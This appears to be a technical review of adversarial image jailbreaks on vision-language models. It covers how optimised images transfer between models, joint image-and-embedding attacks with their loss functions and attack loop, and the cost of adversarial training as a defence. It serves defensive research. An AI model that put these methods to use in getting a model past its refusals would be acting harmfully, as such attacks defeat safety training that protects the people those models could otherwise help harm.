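Every transferred image raised toxicity, but by very different amounts. Images transferred fairly well between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use Vicuna as their language model. An image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's toxicity rate from 9.2% to 17.9%, about a fifth of the increase from an image optimised on LLaVA itself.

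The table also favours the attack because it gives only the most effective of four images for each pair of models, a selection Qi and colleagues disclose. This is realistic in that an attacker could try all four, but a typical image would do worse. The test also measures toxicity, so it does not establish that the transferred images made the target follow harmful requests.

Transfer results also need a suitable baseline, and an ordinary text prompt is not one. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested six VLMs on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and had GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier judge the answers. They describe ImgJP and the corpus-based attack as methods that can optimise an image on a surrogate and transfer it, so at least some of the figures for these attacks probably measure transfer. The success rates under each judge, averaged over the six models, were as follows.

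| Input beside the request | One judge (%) | Other judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 29.2 | 22.6 |
| Blank image | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| Corpus-based image, ε = 16/255 | 41.5 | 36.5 |
| Corpus-based image, unconstrained | 44.1 | 39.8 |
| ImgJP image | 46.1 | 42.1 |

On average, the optimised images did about as well as a blank one. If they had been compared only with text prompts, the optimisation would have appeared to cause an effect that almost any image might have had. But the results varied widely between models. InstructBLIP gave harmful answers to 20% or 11% of requests with a blank image, depending on the judge, and to between 38% and 53% with the optimised images. On the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, the blank image did much better than the corpus-based ones. On Qwen-VL, no result in the table exceeded 13%.

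### A search for transfer across more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for images that transfer between models and largely failed to find them. They worked mainly with Prismatic, a collection of VLMs that differ in known ways, and trained 18 more by combining six language models with three types of vision encoder. This let them check which shared components help an image transfer. They compared each optimised image with its starting image to avoid mistaking a general effect of adding a picture for transfer.

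Images optimised on a single VLM had almost no effect on any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. The starting image, the set of training requests and the safety training of the language model made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised single images against groups of eight VLMs, because attacking several models together had improved transfer in earlier research on image classifiers and text jailbreaks. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, in about as many steps as an attack on one model takes, but failed on every model outside the group.

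Transfer appeared only when the models were nearly identical. Four VLMs had the same encoder, language model and initial projector weights, and differed only in how much extra data they had seen in training. An image optimised on the one with the least data raised the score for harmful and useful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

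Further training of a single model also weakened the effect. An image optimised after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% for an image without optimisation. A developer who fine-tunes a public VLM and keeps the new weights secret may therefore gain some protection from images made for the public version. This protection is unreliable, however, because when Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on eight models closely similar to the target at once, it worked almost as well as one optimised on the target itself.

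One target model resisted even those groups. It had started from the same weights as the others, but they were trained in a single stage, while its developers trained it in two, first the projector alone and then the projector together with the language model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the first stage in effect gives the projector a different starting point, and that the way image features enter the language model is therefore critical for transfer.

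They also conjecture that, because a 512 × 512 image can take roughly 10^1,900,000 different values, a great many images may jailbreak any given model, and little steers the optimiser towards one that also works on other models. That would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one. It would also mean that adding more surrogates is a poor way to find images that transfer, and that restricting the image might work better.

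These findings contradict Niu and colleagues, who had reported that images optimised on versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke LLaVA, InstructBLIP and two other VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues are not sure why the results differ, but they list several problems with the earlier claim. Niu and colleagues did not report success rates without the attack, and their rate for LLaVA, about 25%, is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues observed in their own models without an adversarial image. Niu and colleagues also started from pictures of harmful objects, which may have inflated the rate because they defined success broadly.

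In one especially doubtful published example, LLaVA complied with a harmful request accompanied by a transferred image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the same request without an image, its answer was almost identical. The small share of direct answers on InstructBLIP raises the same doubt. The published figures cannot show that the images transferred, though these objections do not prove that they never did.

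### The 2026 claim of strong transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly did not claim that transfer is impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. Cui and colleagues developed one, called UltraBreak, which changes the loss and restricts the image so that the attack depends less on the surrogate model. They optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B, tested it on five other open VLMs, and used the HarmBench classifier to evaluate the answers.

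Averaged over the five targets, the attack raised the success rate from 6% to 52% on AdvBench, from 41% to 71% on SafeBench and from 35% to 59% on MM-SafetyBench. The older corpus-based image, transferred from the same surrogate, did no better than no attack, with rates of 6%, 41% and 28%. This agrees with the negative findings of 2024.

UltraBreak also changes the text of the request and adds an instruction to begin the answer with a set phrase, so some of the effect could come from the text. Cui and colleagues tested this on four of the targets by leaving out the image. They also tried an image optimised with their new loss but without the restrictions meant to improve transfer. The table gives success rates on AdvBench in percent.

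| Target | No attack | Altered text only | Altered text and unrestricted image | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 21.4 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the altered text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success, so the results for this model provide little evidence about transfer between images, although they raise the reported average. On the other three models, the image raised the average success rate from about 4% with the text alone to 46% with the full attack.

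The ablation did not test a blank image, which Weng and colleagues found to be effective on some models. The unrestricted image is a partial substitute. If any image were enough, the unrestricted one should have worked about as well as the full attack, but on AdvBench it did far worse. The SafeBench results are less clear. On GLM-4.1V, the SafeBench success rate was 8% with the altered text alone, 48% with the unrestricted image and 66% with the full attack, so much of the full attack's gain over text alone may come from the mere presence of an image. Without any attack, the model complied with 46% of the SafeBench requests.

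The quality of the answers also varied. Cui and colleagues scored the AdvBench answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic evaluator that rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. The average was 0.55 for Qwen-VL-Chat, but 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 for GLM-4.1V. The attack did transfer to those two newer models, but considerably less well than the headline average suggests.

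Commercial models gave mixed results. For these tests Cui and colleagues used a small set of requests and left out the most harmful ones.

| Commercial model | No attack (%) | UltraBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 20 |

The attack added 10 to 14 points on the first three models, which are small or old members of their families. It had practically no effect on GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with the image than without it. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests, in which case the increase on GPT-5 is a single answer.

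Cui and colleagues attribute the poor results on the two larger models to the models' size. In experiments within the Qwen family, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target. They expect that images made with a larger surrogate could transfer to larger models, but they lacked the resources to test this. Better safety training or filters around the commercial services could also explain the poor results, and an outside experiment cannot separate these causes.

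The two studies of transfer are compatible. Standard optimisation produces images that work on one model and its close relatives, while a method designed for transfer can transfer better to open models of similar size. So far, this gives an attacker without access to the weights only a limited capability.

### Models these tests leave out

The white-box attacks by Qi et al., Yin et al., Schaeffer et al. and Cui et al. all targeted models with at most 13 billion parameters, most of them built on language models from 2023 or early 2024. None of the attacks targeted Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 or MiMo-V2.5. The VLGuard figures come only from LLaVA-1.5, which had weak refusals before the tuning, so we cannot infer from them how a VLM would fare if its developers had combined RLHF, image-based safety data and preference training from the start.

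The transfer tests extend somewhat further, to the open models GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL and the commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The only Google model tested is the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An attacker can also compute gradients through larger open-weight VLMs with continuous image tokens, so white-box attacks on them are likely to work to some degree. However, the results from small models do not indicate how often those attacks would succeed or how many steps they would need.

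## Optimising the image together with text token embeddings

Adversarial training prepares a model only for attacks that resemble those it met in training. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, give the usual formula:

min_θ E[ max_δ 𝓛(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, x is the input, y is the answer the developer wants, and E is an average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the permitted perturbation δ that makes the wanted answer least likely. The outer minimum is the training, which changes the weights so that the model withstands it. If δ covers only the image, training never includes an attack that also changes the text.

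An attacker who can change both the image and the text is never worse off than one who can change only the image, because they can always leave the text alone. They may be much better off. Suppose the log-probability of a refusal is 10 higher than agreement's, and the best image and the best text suffix each reduce this gap by 6. Neither succeeds alone, but together they would if their effects added up. A model could therefore pass separate tests against images and suffixes and still fail against a combination.

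Adversarial training against attacks in one modality gives only partial protection against attacks in the other. Yin and colleagues tested two methods of training a language model against text attacks, attaching a vision encoder after the training. R2D2 searches for attacks made of real text, while CAT, from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), perturbs token embeddings. Averaged over six VLMs, the image attack ImgJP succeeded on 64% of requests without a defence, 32% after R2D2 and 20% after CAT.

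Lu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a vision encoder trained to resist pixel noise. The success rates of three kinds of text jailbreak changed little, from 64%, 25% and 69% to 68%, 28% and 64%. This is expected, because the vision encoder never processes the text.

These results show that a defence has to cover both modalities, but not that optimising an image and a text together produces a stronger attack than optimising each separately. Yin and colleagues argue that perturbing only one modality may give a weak attack, though they do not directly compare the attacks' strength.

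### Why a real text suffix is awkward

A joint attack would search for an image and a string of text that together make the model comply. Gradients can be used to optimise the pixels, but text is discrete, and eight tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can form roughly 10^36 strings. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* says this kind of search arguably takes too much computation to use during training.

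Optimising the image at the same time makes GCG's token search even harder, because each of its many forward passes must take the image into account. The image also changes at every step, so the best token for the previous image may not be the best for the new one.

The difficulty has also held back defences for text-only models. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails or web pages. It attributes the lack of earlier successes with adversarial training against prompt injection to the computation needed to search for tokens.

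Lu and colleagues nevertheless trained VLMs on real text suffixes. They perturbed images with PGD under a bound of 8/255 and ran 20 iterations of GCG on the text, a short search compared with the 500 iterations Yin and colleagues ran when they used GCG to test their models. Lu and colleagues' algorithm updates the image and the text in separate steps, and the objective for each, as written, leaves out the other. The model then trains on both perturbations at once, but neither was optimised to complement the other.

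In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to make images as hard to attack as text, using an architecture that forces the image features through a discrete bottleneck.

### Replacing the suffix with free vectors

A defender who wants to keep the usual architecture can instead make the text continuous, so that the attack optimises a few embeddings directly without requiring them to match any word. These embeddings follow the request, as a text suffix would. Yin and colleagues tested optimising the image together with suffix embeddings under the label "w/ Adv.Image", as an alternative to their main method, which replaces the image with embeddings too.

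The input is the sequence [I, x_n, P], where I is the image, x_n is a harmful request and P is the set of suffix embeddings. The attack loop below uses the settings of the main method.

1. The software draws four harmful requests. For each one, GPT-4-turbo has written a short affirmative opening c_n and a refusal r_n.
2. The loop starts with an image I and with P set to the embeddings of eight ordinary tokens.
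3. The model processes [I, x_n, P] for all four requests. One backward pass then gives the gradients of the loss with respect to both I and P.
4. Gradient descent updates I and P together, while the model's weights stay fixed. The loop returns to step 3 until it has made 40 updates.

Yin and colleagues used only the opening of an answer for c_n because writing a full harmful answer to every request would be difficult and require manual work. They asked GPT-4-turbo to vary the wording and structure of these openings so that the perturbations would not depend on one stock phrase.

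All four requests share the same I and P, so the loop optimises a single attack to work on the whole batch. After training has updated the weights, the next iteration draws new requests and starts with a new image and new embeddings.

The image I comes before the request and the suffix P, so it can alter how the model represents both, while the suffix can affect only the answer that follows it. The gradient for P stops at the language model's input, but the gradient for I continues back through the projector and the vision encoder. Both gradients depend on the current values of I and P, so the image and suffix can adapt to each other from one step to the next.

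### The target loss and the contrastive loss

Yin and colleagues write their loss for embeddings placed before and after the request. With the image in place of the front embeddings, it becomes

𝓛 = −Σ log p(c_n | I, x_n, P) − λ · Σ log σ( log p(c_n | I, x_n, P) − log p(r_n | I, x_n, P) )

The sums run over the requests in the batch. The part before λ is the target loss, which ImgJP also minimises. The sum after λ, including its minus sign, is the contrastive loss. Yin and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.1.

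The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Applied to a difference of log-probabilities, it simplifies to

σ( log p(c) − log p(r) ) = p(c) / ( p(c) + p(r) )

This share is the probability of agreement if these two replies were the only options. If the opening c is three times as likely as the refusal r, the share is 75% and the contrastive loss is −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29.

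Yin and colleagues added the contrastive loss because earlier work had found that refusals can remain fairly likely even after an attack has raised the probability of agreement, so the model may still refuse when it generates its answer. They rejected the more obvious remedy of adding the refusal's log-probability to the loss to push it down, arguing that this can make the model produce meaningless text.

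An example with one request and invented log-probabilities shows how that could happen. The last column gives the total if plain suppression of the refusal replaces the contrastive loss, with the same weight: −log p(c) + 0.1 · log p(r).

| Situation | log p(c) | log p(r) | Target loss | Contrastive loss | Total | Total with plain suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | −20 | −8 | 20 | 12.00 | 21.20 | 19.20 |
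| Agreement likelier than before, refusal still ahead | −9 | −6 | 9 | 3.05 | 9.30 | 8.40 |
| Agreement ahead | −9 | −15 | 9 | 0.00 | 9.00 | 7.50 |
| Both replies very unlikely | −13 | −60 | 13 | 0.00 | 13.00 | 7.00 |

Agreement is equally likely in the two middle rows, so the target loss is the same for both. The contrastive loss is lower for the row in which agreement is more likely than refusal. In the last row, refusal is almost impossible, but agreement has also become less likely, so the model will probably write something else. Plain suppression still gives this row the best score, because the log-probability of refusal has no lower limit and the attack can keep gaining by reducing it. The contrastive loss is clearly worse for the last row than for the one above it.

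The contrastive loss avoids this because it barely falls any further once agreement is well ahead of the refusal. When the refusal leads by 12, as it does before the attack, reducing that lead by 1 lowers the loss by almost exactly 1. When agreement leads by 6, increasing its lead by 1 lowers the loss by less than 0.002.

Yin and colleagues report no test of plain suppression, so their claim about meaningless text rests on argument alone. Rando and colleagues found that penalising refusals did not improve the attack on Chameleon and sometimes weakened it, which is consistent with the claim. But Chameleon is a different kind of model, and the result does not show that the answers turned into nonsense.

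The contrastive loss cannot replace the target loss either. It depends only on the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities, so −40 against −60 gives the same loss as −4 against −24. Yin and colleagues observed this weakness during training. Their training step uses the same two losses but swaps the replies, making the refusal the target. When they removed the target loss from both the attack and the training step, the trained models gave both replies very low probabilities and often produced strings of disconnected words. Early in training, the attack using only the contrastive loss also failed to make the affirmative opening much more likely, whereas the full loss did so quickly.

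Yin and colleagues trained three 13-billion-parameter models and attacked them with ImgJP to measure how much each loss helps. These models were trained against embeddings instead of the image, so the results apply to the image version only by analogy. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Losses used in the attack and the training step | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
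| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrastive only | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Target only | 23 | 18 | 0 |

Both losses helped on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate was zero for every version, so the versions could not be distinguished. Removing either loss changed both the attack and the training step, so the results do not show whether the contrastive loss strengthens the attack or helps mainly by teaching the model to prefer refusals. The weight of the contrastive loss, λ, seems to matter little above a certain level. On MiniGPT-4, the success rates at λ = 0.1 and λ = 10 differed by only 2 percentage points.

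### Pixels and embeddings as variables

On LLaVA-1.5, the attack optimises 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 pixel values. The eight suffix embeddings add 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 values in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8 × 5,120 = 40,960 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The attack therefore adjusts about eight to ten times as many pixel values as embedding values.

These counts are a poor guide to each part's influence. The projector computes each image token from only 1,024 numbers, so the token, unlike a suffix embedding, cannot take every value in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, and a defender may impose a tighter bound, but Yin and colleagues describe no limit on the embeddings.

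Optimising free embeddings alone can be very effective. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), an attack on part of the prompt's embeddings made the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat give the targeted affirmative response every time, after an average of only 8.8 forward and backward passes.

This strength could be a drawback in a joint attack. If the suffix embeddings lower the loss within a few steps, the gradients may become small before the image has changed much, and the model would then get little training on difficult images. Yin and colleagues do not report how much of the joint attack's effect comes from the image and how much from the suffix, so it is unclear whether this happens.

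### Embeddings that nobody can type

The model converts typed text into entries from its fixed table of embeddings, but an optimised vector can lie anywhere between or beyond those entries. *MixAT* (2025) notes that perturbed embeddings generally do not correspond to any tokens. In contrast, anyone can save an optimised image as a file and upload it, with only small rounding errors in the pixel values.

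The attacker in the joint attack is therefore stronger than a user who can add only eight tokens of text. Every string of eight tokens is also a possible choice of eight embeddings, so the best embeddings must lower the loss at least as much as the best string. A model that refused for every image and every choice of eight embeddings would also refuse for every image with any eight-token suffix.

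Training cannot establish this for every choice because it includes only the perturbations found in 40 steps. The guarantee would also not cover longer suffixes, such as the 32-token ones in Yin and colleagues' GCG tests, or jailbreaks that rewrite the request.

Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can use free embeddings, because they can bypass the text input and pass vectors to the language model directly. They cannot do this with a commercial service that accepts only text and images. Embeddings optimised on another model would not help either, because different models have different embedding spaces, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* points out.

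Training against an attacker with unrealistic powers can still be useful if the robustness carries over to real text, but the evidence on this is mixed. In Yin and colleagues' tests on six VLMs, GCG, a real text attack, succeeded on 59% of requests without a defence, 23% after R2D2, which trains on text, and 10% after CAT, which trains on embeddings. R2D2 and CAT also differ in other ways, so the type of training attack may not be the only cause of CAT's better result.

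Chen and colleagues got a worse result with prompt injection. They gave the attacker ten free embeddings and trained Llama 3.1 8B in six configurations, with five or ten attack steps. Simple injections written from fixed templates then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text alone. In one configuration, accuracy on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro fell to 26%, compared with 47% after training on fixed text.

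Ten attack steps always gave better protection than five, so a longer loop, like the 40 steps used for VLMs, might have done even better. The test also didn't include optimised text attacks, which are the attacks that training on embeddings would be most likely to help against. But the loss of accuracy suggests that training against inputs no user could enter can damage a model's ordinary abilities.

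A joint attack that succeeds with freely optimised embeddings may have no equivalent in real text. An attacker would have to replace each vector with a vocabulary entry, and even the nearest entry may be far enough away to destroy the effect. The conversion sometimes works. Niu and colleagues turned optimised image tokens into text that jailbroke LLaMA-2, although they used 20 candidate strings to do it. Published attacks on VLMs also combine image noise with adapted text, and these attacks, rather than the free-embedding one, are the evidence that the threat is real.

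## Why adversarial training with images is slow, and how much memory it takes

Adversarial training repeatedly finds a strong attack, then updates the model's weights so that it refuses despite the attack. Lu and colleagues note that the min-max formula for this procedure comes from research on image classifiers, where Madry and colleagues set it out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Nobody can compute the formula's inner maximum, the strongest possible attack, exactly for a large neural network. Training therefore approximates it, which takes many passes through the model for each update of the weights.

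### The two alternating steps

Yin and colleagues trained six VLMs this way. After the attack loop updates the perturbation 40 times, the training step holds it fixed and updates the weights once to lower the sum of two losses, 𝓛_def + 𝓛_utility.

The defence loss, 𝓛_def, is the attack loss with the refusal and the affirmative opening swapped. The utility loss uses four ordinary questions about ordinary images:

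𝓛_utility = −Σ log p(y_j | I_j, q_j)

Here I_j is an image, q_j a question about it and y_j the reference answer. The defence loss alone would reward a model that refuses everything. Yin and colleagues removed the utility loss for three 13-billion-parameter models and had GPT-4-turbo rate their answers to 100 ordinary questions from 1 to 10. The average rating fell from 6.81 to 2.10 for MiniGPT-4 and from 7.34 to 1.97 for InstructBLIP, because the models refused many harmless questions. For LLaVA-1.5 it fell only from 7.45 to 7.29. Yin and colleagues trained these models against embeddings instead of images, but training against images carries the same risk of refusing too much.

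Yin and colleagues trained on a small dataset of 100 harmful requests and 500 ordinary image–question pairs. They ran 250 iterations, each with four requests and four pairs, so on average each harmful request was used ten times and each ordinary pair twice.

This procedure follows Madry and colleagues' formula except that the attack and training steps minimise different losses. In the formula, the attacker raises the same loss that the developer lowers. That works for a classifier, because an attacker who makes the correct label unlikely necessarily makes some wrong label likely. But a language model that no longer refuses may produce gibberish instead of a harmful answer, so the attack loss targets the affirmative opening.

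### Why old attacks do not suffice

Computing a set of adversarial images once and reusing them throughout training would save nearly all of this work, but each image is fitted to the weights it was optimised on and can lose its effect as they change. Schaeffer and colleagues saw such an image lose most of its effect after further training, even though nobody had trained the model to resist it. Training against the image would presumably make it useless sooner.

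Each training iteration needs a new attack on the current weights. Once the model refuses in the presence of stored adversarial images, further training on them has little effect, but an attacker who has the final weights can still optimise a new image against them. Training on stored attacks would then resemble ordinary safety tuning with an unusual dataset, and the VLGuard results show that ordinary tuning protects unevenly against newly optimised attacks.

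Yin and colleagues start each attack from scratch because every iteration draws new requests. A compromise that takes less compute would be to start from the previous perturbation and correct it in a few steps.

### Counting the work in one iteration

With the settings that Yin and colleagues give, the attack accounts for an estimated 96% of the sequences the model processes in each training iteration. Their loss compares the probabilities of two replies, so the model processes each request twice, once followed by the affirmative opening and once by the refusal. With four requests, each attack step processes 4 × 2 = 8 sequences, and 40 steps process 320. The training step processes those eight sequences again, along with four ordinary questions, which adds 12 for a total of 332.

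In LLaVA-1.5, an image adds 576 tokens to every sequence. For comparison, the main method of Yin and colleagues replaces the image in the attack with eight freely optimised embeddings. The table counts only the positions that the image or its replacement takes up.

| Part of the iteration | Sequences | Positions with an adversarial image | Positions with 8 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack loop | 320 | 184,320 | 2,560 |
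| Training step, harmful requests | 8 | 4,608 | 64 |
| Training step, ordinary questions | 4 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Total | 332 | 191,232 | 4,928 |

The ordinary questions come with real images in both versions, so their row is the same.

The factor of 39 between the totals overstates the difference in runtime, because the model also processes the system prompt, the request, the suffix embeddings and the reply. If these add 100 positions to every sequence, the image version processes about 224,000 positions per iteration and the embedding version about 38,000, a factor of 5.9. The factor would be 8.5 with 60 extra positions and 4.4 with 150.

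Images also have to pass through the vision encoder. In ordinary fine-tuning with a frozen encoder, a developer can compute each image's features once and store them. For 500 images, this would take about 0.6 GB at 16 bits per number. The stored features stay valid while the projector changes, because the projector comes after the encoder. An attack on pixels can't reuse stored features, because every step changes the image. The encoder has to process the changed image each time, and the gradient has to pass back through the encoder to the pixels.

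Yin and colleagues mention the "heavy vision encoder" as one reason adversarial training takes so much computation. In LLaVA-1.5, it appears to be a minor one. The computation for each position is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it passes through, and more than 95% of the parameters are in the language model. The four requests share one image, so the encoder only has to process it once per step, while the language model processes eight sequences. Most of the extra computation comes from processing the image tokens in the language model.

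Some of that work may be avoidable. The image comes before the request, so the model computes the same internal results for it in all eight sequences of an attack step. Software could compute them once, reuse them for all eight continuations, and add up the gradients. The attack loop would then process 40 × 576 = 23,040 image positions instead of 184,320. This is a deduction from the architecture, not a published result, but it means the count in the table is for a straightforward implementation and is not a lower limit.

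### Measured runtimes

Yin and colleagues measured the average time for an iteration, including both steps, on LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Besides the image and embedding versions, they tested an extension of latent adversarial training (LAT), a method from research on text-only models. LAT perturbs vectors inside the language model. In this experiment, it perturbed the representations of image and text tokens at the model's input and at four of its later layers.

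The last column multiplies the time per iteration by the 250 iterations of a full run.

| Model | Perturbation in training | Seconds per iteration | GPU memory (MB) | Hours for 250 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Image and suffix embeddings | 84.42 | 32,869 | 5.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Latent (LAT) | 55.74 | 31,895 | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | Embeddings only | 20.73 | 30,291 | 1.4 |
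| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | Image and suffix embeddings | 263.56 | 66,092 | 18.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | Latent (LAT) | 192.39 | 64,158 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | Embeddings only | 38.70 | 57,475 | 2.7 |

Training with images took 4.1 times as long as training with embeddings on the smaller model and 6.8 times as long on the larger one. Both ratios are close to those expected from the number of positions, which supports Yin and colleagues' explanation that the large number of image tokens causes most of the slowdown.

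LAT partly tests whether the encoder causes the slowdown. It keeps all 576 image tokens in the sequence but changes no pixels, so it needs no gradient through the encoder. It still took 2.7 and 5.0 times as long as the embedding version, so long sequences slow training even without that gradient.

The remaining gap between LAT and the image version was 29 seconds per iteration on the 7B model and 71 seconds on the 13B model. Both models use the same encoder, so the gap should have been about the same if the encoder were the only cause. Differences in how the two attacks were programmed may account for some of the gap.

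The image version also slowed down more with model size than the number of positions can explain. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters nearly doubles the computation per position, so the embedding version took 1.9 times as long, as expected, but the image version took 3.1 times as long. The larger model may have nearly filled the GPU's memory, which can force software to process sequences in smaller groups or recompute intermediate results, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

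The extra training time did little to improve robustness. Yin and colleagues' ImgJP attacks succeeded on 5% of requests against the 7B model trained with images and on none against the 13B model, and the embedding versions did about equally well. After LAT, the rates were 10% for the 7B model and 3% for the 13B model. With 100 test requests and one training run for each version, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

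According to the same paper, a training run with the embedding method takes around four hours on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. The table's figures for that method, based on the measured times, are lower, at 1.4 hours on the smaller LLaVA model and 2.7 on the larger. The four hours may be a rough figure for all six VLMs, or may include work outside the timed iterations, such as having GPT-4-turbo write the replies. The ratios between the methods are more dependable than the absolute times.

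These measurements also come from one group, which tested two sizes of one model with one set of training settings. Yin and colleagues presented the work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. An unofficial online summary of the conference version gives the same three runtimes for the 13B model as the 2025 paper, but different average attack success rates. For example, ImgJP's average success against the untrained models is 51% in the summary and 64% in the 2025 paper. The summary is not a reliable substitute for the conference paper, but nothing in it suggests that the group measured the runtimes again.

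Adversarial training would probably take more compute for models that represent images with more tokens. Qwen3-VL uses 784 tokens for an 896 × 896 image, which would raise the count for the attack loop to 250,880 token positions if all other settings stayed the same.

### From "prohibitive" to a day on one GPU

In 2023, Qi and colleagues dismissed adversarial training as a defence against their own attack, partly because the computation it required was "prohibitive for modern models of the LLM scale". This was a fair judgement for training a model from scratch. Running a 40-step attack before each weight update multiplies the computation per update by about 41. Liu and colleagues trained the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 in about a day on eight A100s, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. With that attack added, the same training would take nearly 8,000 GPU-hours.

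Yin and colleagues avoid most of this computation by starting from a finished model and making only 250 updates. Even with images, the 13B model would need about 18 hours on one GPU, a tenth of the computation used to train it originally. So the 2023 judgement no longer holds for fine-tuning models of this size. Adversarial training with images is slower than training on embeddings or ordinary safety tuning, but a small research group can do it. There are no comparable measurements to support either conclusion for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

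Qi and colleagues raised two further objections that faster hardware would not resolve. First, most defences of this kind were designed for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, whereas a VLM's output is open-ended. Training the model towards written refusals is a workable solution, but it covers only the kinds of request for which someone has written refusals. Second, such defences assume a small perturbation bound, but a jailbreak image does not have to look normal. A developer can drop the bound during training, as Yin and colleagues do for their embeddings, but the attack loop then has a far larger space to search and may need more steps to find the worst cases.

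### Why memory rises less than runtime

Training with images increased memory use by only 9% on the 7B model and 15% on the 13B model, mainly because the 40 attack steps run one after another and the software can discard each step's intermediate results before it begins the next. The 40 steps therefore take about 40 times as long as one step but need no more memory.

Weights and activations take up most of the memory during a single step. The backward pass needs each layer's activations to compute the gradients, so the software has to keep them until the backward pass reaches that layer. Activations take more memory as the number of positions grows, while the weights take the same amount whatever the input.

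At 16 bits per number, 7 billion weights take up about 14 GB, close to half of the 30 GB that the embedding version used. The share may well have been larger. The embedding version used 27 GB more memory with the 13B model than with the 7B model, or around 4.5 bytes for each of the roughly 6 billion additional parameters. That is closer to the four bytes of a 32-bit weight than to the two bytes of a 16-bit weight. If the weights were stored at 32 bits, they would fill most of the memory, but other items that grow with the model could also explain the increase.

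The Hugging Face download page for *SafeMLLM-LLaVA-7B*, one of the models that Yin and colleagues trained, lists about 18 GB of GPU memory for answering questions at 16 bits and about 26 GB for the ImgJP attack. Computing gradients for the pixels thus takes roughly 8 GB more than normal use, even without adversarial training.

A further reason is inferred from the training procedure, since Yin and colleagues do not break down their memory figures. The reported memory is presumably the peak over the whole iteration. The embedding version uses no images in its attack loop, but its training step still processes four ordinary questions with real images, because the utility loss requires them. It therefore needs space for 4 × 576 = 2,304 image tokens during every iteration. If the software processes all 12 sequences of the training step together, the image version needs space for 6,912. The peak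 image-token counts would then differ by a factor of three, compared with a factor of 39 for the counts over the whole iteration. Activations are also only part of the total memory.

Two techniques make it possible to train models of this size on one GPU at all. Neither makes the attack loop faster.

**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** reduces the number of weights that training changes. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

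W′ = W + B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, chosen here for illustration, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. Yin and colleagues train the projector and LoRA corrections to the language model, and leave the vision encoder frozen.

LoRA saves a lot of memory because full training stores a gradient for every weight, as well as the weight itself. Adam, the most common optimiser, also stores two running averages per weight. For 7 billion weights, this can come to 14 GB for the weights, 14 GB for the gradients and 56 GB for the averages. The total of 84 GB, before counting activations, is more than the 80 GB on the largest A100. With LoRA, gradients and averages are stored only for the small matrices and the projector.

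LoRA does not help in the attack loop, because the loop changes no weights and the gradient still has to pass back through every layer of the frozen language model to reach the image.

**Gradient checkpointing** sharply reduces memory use by storing fewer activations. During the forward pass, the software keeps only a few of them, typically the input to each layer, and discards the rest. It recomputes the discarded ones one layer at a time during the backward pass, which adds an extra forward pass to each step. In an attack step with frozen weights, the backward pass takes about as long as the forward pass, so checkpointing makes the step roughly 50% slower.

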